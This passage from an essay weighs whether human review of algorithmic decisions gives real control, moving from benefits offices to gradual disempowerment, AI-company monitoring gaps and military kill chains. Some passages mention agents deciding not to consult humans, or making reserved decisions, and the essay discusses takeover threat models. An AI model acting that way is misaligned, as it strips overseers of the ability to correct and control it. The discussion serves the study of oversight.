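| Friction at the decision | Judging first, questions about assumptions, explicit confirmation of consequential steps | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Choice of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do alone, review in batches, automated checks | An automated check did far better than people in Anthropic's trial. The catch rate for batches is unknown |
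| Monitoring of reviewers | Review times, override rates, seeded errors | Useful for measurement, with little evidence that they improve the oversight of agents |
| Training | Unaided practice, critical reading of AI output, noticing one's own fatigue | Warnings alone do little. Unaided practice lacks a direct test |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Indirect |
| Role | Relevant expertise, no personal gain from approval, no output targets | Indirect |

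Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these. They note that breaks, rotation and seeded errors don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so they keep working when that judgement fails. This is a good reason to prefer them to another reminder to think carefully.

### Making the agency prove it first

None of these remedies addresses whether the system should be in use at all. Green expects better design and training to help somewhat, but doubts that they can fully fix human oversight. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before adopting it.

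The agency first has to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses should be forbidden whatever the safeguards, and Green includes police facial recognition among these. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless careful tests show that the algorithm helps them.

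Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm would also have to show that they can. He suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring after adoption. The agency would have to publish its report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the City Council's approval for surveillance technology. If something went wrong, the debate would then start with the leaders who adopted the system, and it would be harder to use a frontline worker as a moral crumple zone.

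Testing human review costs money, though early experiments can be cheap. Buçinca and her colleagues paid 260 people $2.50 each, or $650 before bonuses. Tests with practitioners take staff away from their work, and a small town can't just rely on another town's results, because reviewers' performance depends on local workload and rules.

Delay is a more serious problem, because people keep making the decisions while an agency prepares its report, and they may be worse at it than the algorithm, as most of the judges in the bail study were. Software also changes often, and reviewing every update in full would be unworkable. An agency could repeat just the test with planted errors after a small update and keep the full process for major changes.

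The process is also open to capture. The agency that wants the tool writes the case for it, the vendor may supply the tests, and people who depend on benefits may not have time to attend council meetings. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge. Independent testers and a pass mark set in advance would help. Without them, the council may rubber-stamp the agency's reports.

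### One benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 2,000 applications a week. Its software recommends granting 1,500 and refusing 500, but 30 of the recommended grants and 50 of the recommended refusals are wrong. Ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week for files, which allows nine minutes per file. A proper review takes 24 minutes, including a call to the applicant. The office would need about 27 reviewers to review every file properly.

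Suppose that reviewers catch 30% of the errors in nine minutes. Each week 56 errors get through, and 35 of them are wrongful refusals. The office could spend the same 300 hours differently:

| Work | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every proposed refusal | 500 | 200 |
| Full review of grants that an automated check flags | 50 | 20 |
| Full review of a random sample of other grants | 75 | 30 |
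| Planted errors | 25 | 10 |
| Second reviewer for disagreements | 50 | 20 |
| Feedback and practice on closed files | | 20 |

If full review raises the catch rate to 60%, wrongful refusals fall from 35 a week to 20. Wrong grants could become slightly more common. If the automated check flags ten of the 30 and reviewers confirm six of those, about 23 get through, compared with 21 before. The office would accept slightly more overpayment so that fewer people lose money they are owed. It would also have to decide not to pursue applicants for its own mistakes, because repaying the money could ruin some of them, as happened in the Netherlands.

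Reviewers need information from outside the software, such as from a phone call, as much as they need extra time. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff still chose to investigate around 30% of the cases shown with the lowest risk scores, apparently because they had other information. A benefits reviewer who sees only the software's summary has no such information.

Some of the remedies conflict. If every proposed refusal goes to a reviewer, she can guess the software's answer before she opens the file, which defeats the purpose of judging first. The office can still hide the software's reason until she has written one line giving the ground for refusal she found, or saying that there is none. If her finding differs from the software's, the file goes to a second reviewer. She writes the same line whether she agrees or disagrees, so this also removes the penalty for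 overriding. The office can easily add planted errors by using altered copies of closed files that never reach an applicant, but these would conflict with a daily output target, which the office should drop.

Reviewers need power over the software as well as over individual files. For example, a reviewer who finds the same mistake in three files could be allowed to suspend all refusals made on that ground until someone has investigated.

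The 60% is an assumption, but the office could test it. It would plant 100 errors in four weeks, and if reviewers caught 60, the true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. Under Green's proposal, the office would run this test on closed files before adopting the software, using the workload it planned, and publish the result. If reviewers missed most of the errors even with 24 minutes and a telephone, the office should not let the software recommend refusals.

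## Does keeping people in their posts keep humans in control?

If the benefits office's reviewers failed their test, the office could give up the software, or keep it and dismiss the reviewers. Some people would keep the reviewers even if they caught hardly any errors, since they believe a society stays under human control partly because people do its work.

### How human influence could shrink without a takeover

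Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about whole societies:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't treat all of them too badly.
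3. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, that need shrinks. Firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. Where they already reward something harmful, AI may pursue it more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies can use the wealth they gain from AI to lobby for weaker rules on AI.
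6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no AI system seized power and each one may have done what its owner asked.

The second step has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. But they still need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI could also weaken this check on governments.

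One way to try to keep humans in control is to keep people as judges, officials, officers and managers, even where a machine would do the job better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies and countries gain by getting around it.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he argues that people who own capital would receive the income AI earns. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also keep their power if their AI systems did what they wanted. Truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger, and a group that small could probably coordinate to avoid it. He guesses that all humans losing power while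 developers still control their AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that developers don't control. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

His objection weakens the sixth step but strengthens the case for keeping people in some posts. If the main danger is a few leaders with obedient machines, it matters a great deal whether those leaders still need subordinates who can refuse orders.

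Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But opponents need means of resisting, such as strikes, votes and refusals, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens these.

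The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first step, arguing that the theory depends on today's institutions being healthy enough for people to notice and correct problems. If they aren't, keeping current officials in place preserves less human control than it seems to.

### The post can outlast the power

Suppose a country bars AI from serving as a judge, but every judge signs whatever judgment the court's software drafts. The judges would keep their posts but lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future for politicians, who might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already says.

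Britain has a much older example. Every act of Parliament needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and nobody thinks the monarch decides what becomes law. *Humans in the Loop* similarly likens people in "stand-in" roles, whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, to royalty who appear on special occasions.

An official can also lose influence before a decision reaches her. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that a military AI agent may decide when to collect more evidence and when to call on a human. An officer with the power to reject a proposed strike still can't reject the agent's decision not to consult her if she never hears of it.

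AI companies may be the first organisations to find out how much control people keep when posts are reserved for them. A November 2026 report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes the situation at these companies (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development in which agents do most of a task and people supervise rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. AI agents also filter and summarise the results of safety tests, so an executive who approves a release relies heavily on evidence that AI has selected.

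The public may find the human presence reassuring anyway. *Humans in the Loop* cites a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. A government therefore has a reason to include a person in the process whether or not she affects the result. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask in *Strange Loops* whether it matters if humans merely appear to be in the loop. It matters for disempowerment because people who believe a judge is deciding their cases have little reason to demand that a judge decide them.

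### What a reviewer who seldom overrules can still do

The comparison with the monarch leaves out the possibility that an official who approves 9,999 proposals and refuses one has justified her post with that refusal. Her approval rate also can't show whether she would have refused a worse order, because she may never have received one.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe what the United States could lose if federal employees were replaced by AI agents, which would by default obey and keep secrets. Employees may refuse to break the law, and the law protects them from dismissal for refusing. They may fear prosecution under a later president or have moral commitments. Some talk to the press or Congress, which is how the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public. Because people work slowly, courts also have time to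 stop an unlawful action before it is complete.

Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), an essay about the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, compares civil servants to ballast because their number and continuity resist sudden change. The number matters because each person who knows about an illegal programme might expose it. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so, and they decide independently. If the programme needs 50 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the chance is 14%. A law that keeps one responsible human at the top of each system would therefore preserve little of this protection.

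Keeping people in their posts slows good changes as well as bad ones. Voters may want a new government to act quickly, and an official who delays an unlawful order might also delay a lawful one she dislikes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an elected president benefits from a more responsive bureaucracy. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, raises nearly the opposite concern, that automation will make the bureaucracy harder to remove. Which view is right probably depends on who can change the software.

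Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, several of which don't require frequent overrides. A person can provide friction, as she would if regulators required human approval of individual high-speed trades. She can provide resilience by stopping a system that has gone badly wrong. She can also fill a "warm body" role, whose purpose is to preserve a human job, however little she contributes to the decision.

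Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that employing someone only because the law requires it still has some value, because people with wages pay taxes and buy things. But it gives the worker little bargaining power, since her employer doesn't need her work and would be glad if she left.

The effect on dignity is harder to assess. On the strong view, a decision about a person is more humane simply because another person took part. A weaker view is that the human must do something useful, such as listening to the applicant or letting her contest the result. Rubber-stamping could protect dignity only on the strong view, and it is hard to see how an applicant gains dignity from the signature of someone who didn't read her file.

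Most of what a rarely overruling official can do requires less expertise than checking the machine's ordinary work:

| Power | Understanding | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an extreme order | Enough to see that it is extreme | Little | Courage, and protection from dismissal |
| Leak | Knowledge of what the organisation is doing | Little | Information that the system hasn't filtered, and a safe way to pass it on |
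| Resign | Enough to know what she objects to | Enough to be hard to replace | Another source of income |
| Slow a process down | Little | Little | A rule that the system must wait for her |
| Answer to those affected | A good grasp of the case and the reasons | Judgement and the ability to listen | Freedom to change the result |
| Use legal power to restore human control | Knowledge of how the system works and what depends on it | Staff who can do the work without it | Support from people outside the organisation |

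The best reply to the objection from nominal oversight is that people who would fail any test of how many errors they catch might still be a good safeguard against a tyrant. A soldier, for example, doesn't have to understand a targeting model to refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Would these powers last?

The reply works best when the order looks extreme, but many harmful policies consist of thousands of ordinary decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people automated notices of debts they supposedly owed the government. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that officials gradually removed human review of the notices, and that hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful. An official who signed such notices one at a time would not have seen anything as extreme as an order to shoot.

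Routine approval might also dull a person's reaction to something plainly dangerous, as it seemed to do in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts. A dangerous shell command is much harder to recognise than an order to attack civilians, so the problem is probably less severe for soldiers than the trial suggests. The trial may be a better guide to the risk for an official who approves software changes at a tax office.

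Independence may be the most fragile of the three requirements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference to AI from disempowerment. Deference becomes harmful when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. An official can safely rely on software for the details of tax law and still recognise cruelty. But if the same software writes a briefing that describes peaceful protesters as terrorists, she may obey even though her values haven't changed.

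People who learn from the same system may also make the same mistake. If the 50 people in the illegal programme all read one AI summary that makes it look lawful, they might all stay silent. If they all decided alike, the chance of exposure would be 5%, the same as for one person. They might not notice the influence, just as the analysts in the coin-flip trial didn't. Officials would need other sources of information, such as complaints from the public, site visits and colleagues who trained without the system.

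Resigning also loses its force, because it puts pressure on an employer who can't easily replace the employee, and the argument for reserving these posts applies precisely where a machine could do the work. The law would have to prevent the machine from going ahead without the employee. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes building this into the system by requiring that a model's output can't directly trigger force or other grave action. Staff must also be able to override the output without disrupting their work and see which model, data and rules produced it, and difficult cases must go automatically to a higher level. These measures make a refusal effective, but they don't stop a leader from appointing people who never refuse.

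Competition would continue to discourage any delay. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. People then lose the capacity to challenge AI, which makes further delegation look even more reasonable. Engin and colleagues describe a related problem they call the accountability-capability paradox, in which people become less able to meaningfully second-guess a system as its performance improves. Both accounts are theoretical, and the evidence on deskilling is too mixed to show how fast such a cycle would run.

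Legal power might still be worth keeping as a reserve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A judge who has signed every draft the software produced for ten years could legally start writing her own judgments tomorrow. That is realistic only if she and her clerks still know how and the court could cope with the delay. A court could test this by working without the software for a week each year.

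The monarch's position also suggests that a power nobody has used for generations may be impossible to revive, even though no one has abolished it. A king could legally refuse a bill, but he has no ministers who would support him and no public that expects him to govern.

### Would open automation be better than a façade?

If a reviewer adds nothing, an agency could admit that a machine decides and accept liability for every mistake. The agency would then pay for errors it can prevent by fixing the system, and no clerk would become a moral crumple zone. Applicants would know what they were challenging, and the agency could spend the reviewers' wages on appeals. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that debates about oversight usually centre on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks they should also ask whether the person affected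 can understand, question and reshape the decision. Telling that person that a machine decided, and offering a good appeal, might help them more than a reviewer they never see.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and then took money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* reports that a later audit found 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so reviewers may not account for the whole gap, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. But the gap suggests that even poor review can prevent a lot of harm when the automated system is bad enough.

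Liability did eventually have an effect. The state reversed about 44,000 fraud findings and refunded $21 million, and after a class action it agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. But liability works only after the harm is done, and only if victims discover what happened and can afford legal action. O'Keefe and colleagues note that compensation is especially hard to win from the US federal government. Liability is also a weak deterrent to a leader who wants to persecute opponents, since taxpayers would pay the damages.

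Open automation would also lose things that money can't replace. A review essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what prison or the loss of benefits would mean. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, which established that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it. A token judge fails this test as badly as a machine does, because she may listen kindly and then sign what the software drafted. The essay's argument therefore supports keeping a human judge only if she really decides.

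Engin and colleagues add that accountability requires a human who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. Having one AI system review another adds a step but no responsible person. A minister who answered personally for an automated scheme might meet part of this requirement. But after Robodebt, it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

Open automation, with liability and a real appeal to a human, seems better than a token reviewer for decisions that an agency can easily reverse and that have a checkable answer, such as calculating a routine payment. Automation gives up too much in decisions about imprisonment or the use of force, where people who refuse, leak or delay are most valuable and compensation is least adequate. For those decisions, the better response to token oversight is to give the person in the post real power.

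### Which powers should people keep?

Engin and colleagues propose a "non-delegable core" of government decisions. It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must take part in making these decisions, not just review the output afterwards, because only a person can bear responsibility for them. They don't claim that people decide better than machines.

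Read literally, the list is so broad that it would cover most child welfare cases and many refusals of benefits. An office with thousands of such cases would face the same pressure to sign quickly as the offices that already do. Taking part in a decision also doesn't guarantee any judgement, since a supervisor may read the recommendation and agree with it only because she has four minutes for the case.

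*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) borrows a narrower approach from American administrative law, under which Congress may delegate only limited powers to agencies. It suggests that people, or AI systems under close human instruction, should design the most important rules, such as how much risk is acceptable or when the military may use autonomous AI. This leaves people far fewer decisions, so they could spend more time on each. But whoever writes the rules may never see how those rules affect a particular family, so they would still depend on appeals, complaints and inspections.

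Pistillo and colleagues' proposal for AI companies comes closest to testing whether people in these posts still have power. Each company would list the decisions it reserves for humans, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting down agents. It would also report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. To test the judgement of the human approvers, it would plant flawed proposals and report the share they override.

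This test would show whether executives notice a flaw, but not whether they would stop a release they knew to be dangerous if stopping it meant losing to a competitor, because they lose nothing by rejecting a test proposal. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how well people do in real cases, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build some of the protection into government AI, for example by designing it to report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders. If that worked, a country would depend less on brave people in the right jobs. But a leader who controlled the software could try to remove the feature, which is easier than persuading thousands of employees to keep quiet.

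Reserving decisions for a few people also has a weakness, which is that those people control the software. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that democracies should use AI in ways that decentralise power. At AI companies, the reserved decisions belong to chief executives, chief scientists and a few committees. This may stop a machine from acting alone, but it does little to stop those few people from using obedient machines for something a larger staff would have refused to do.
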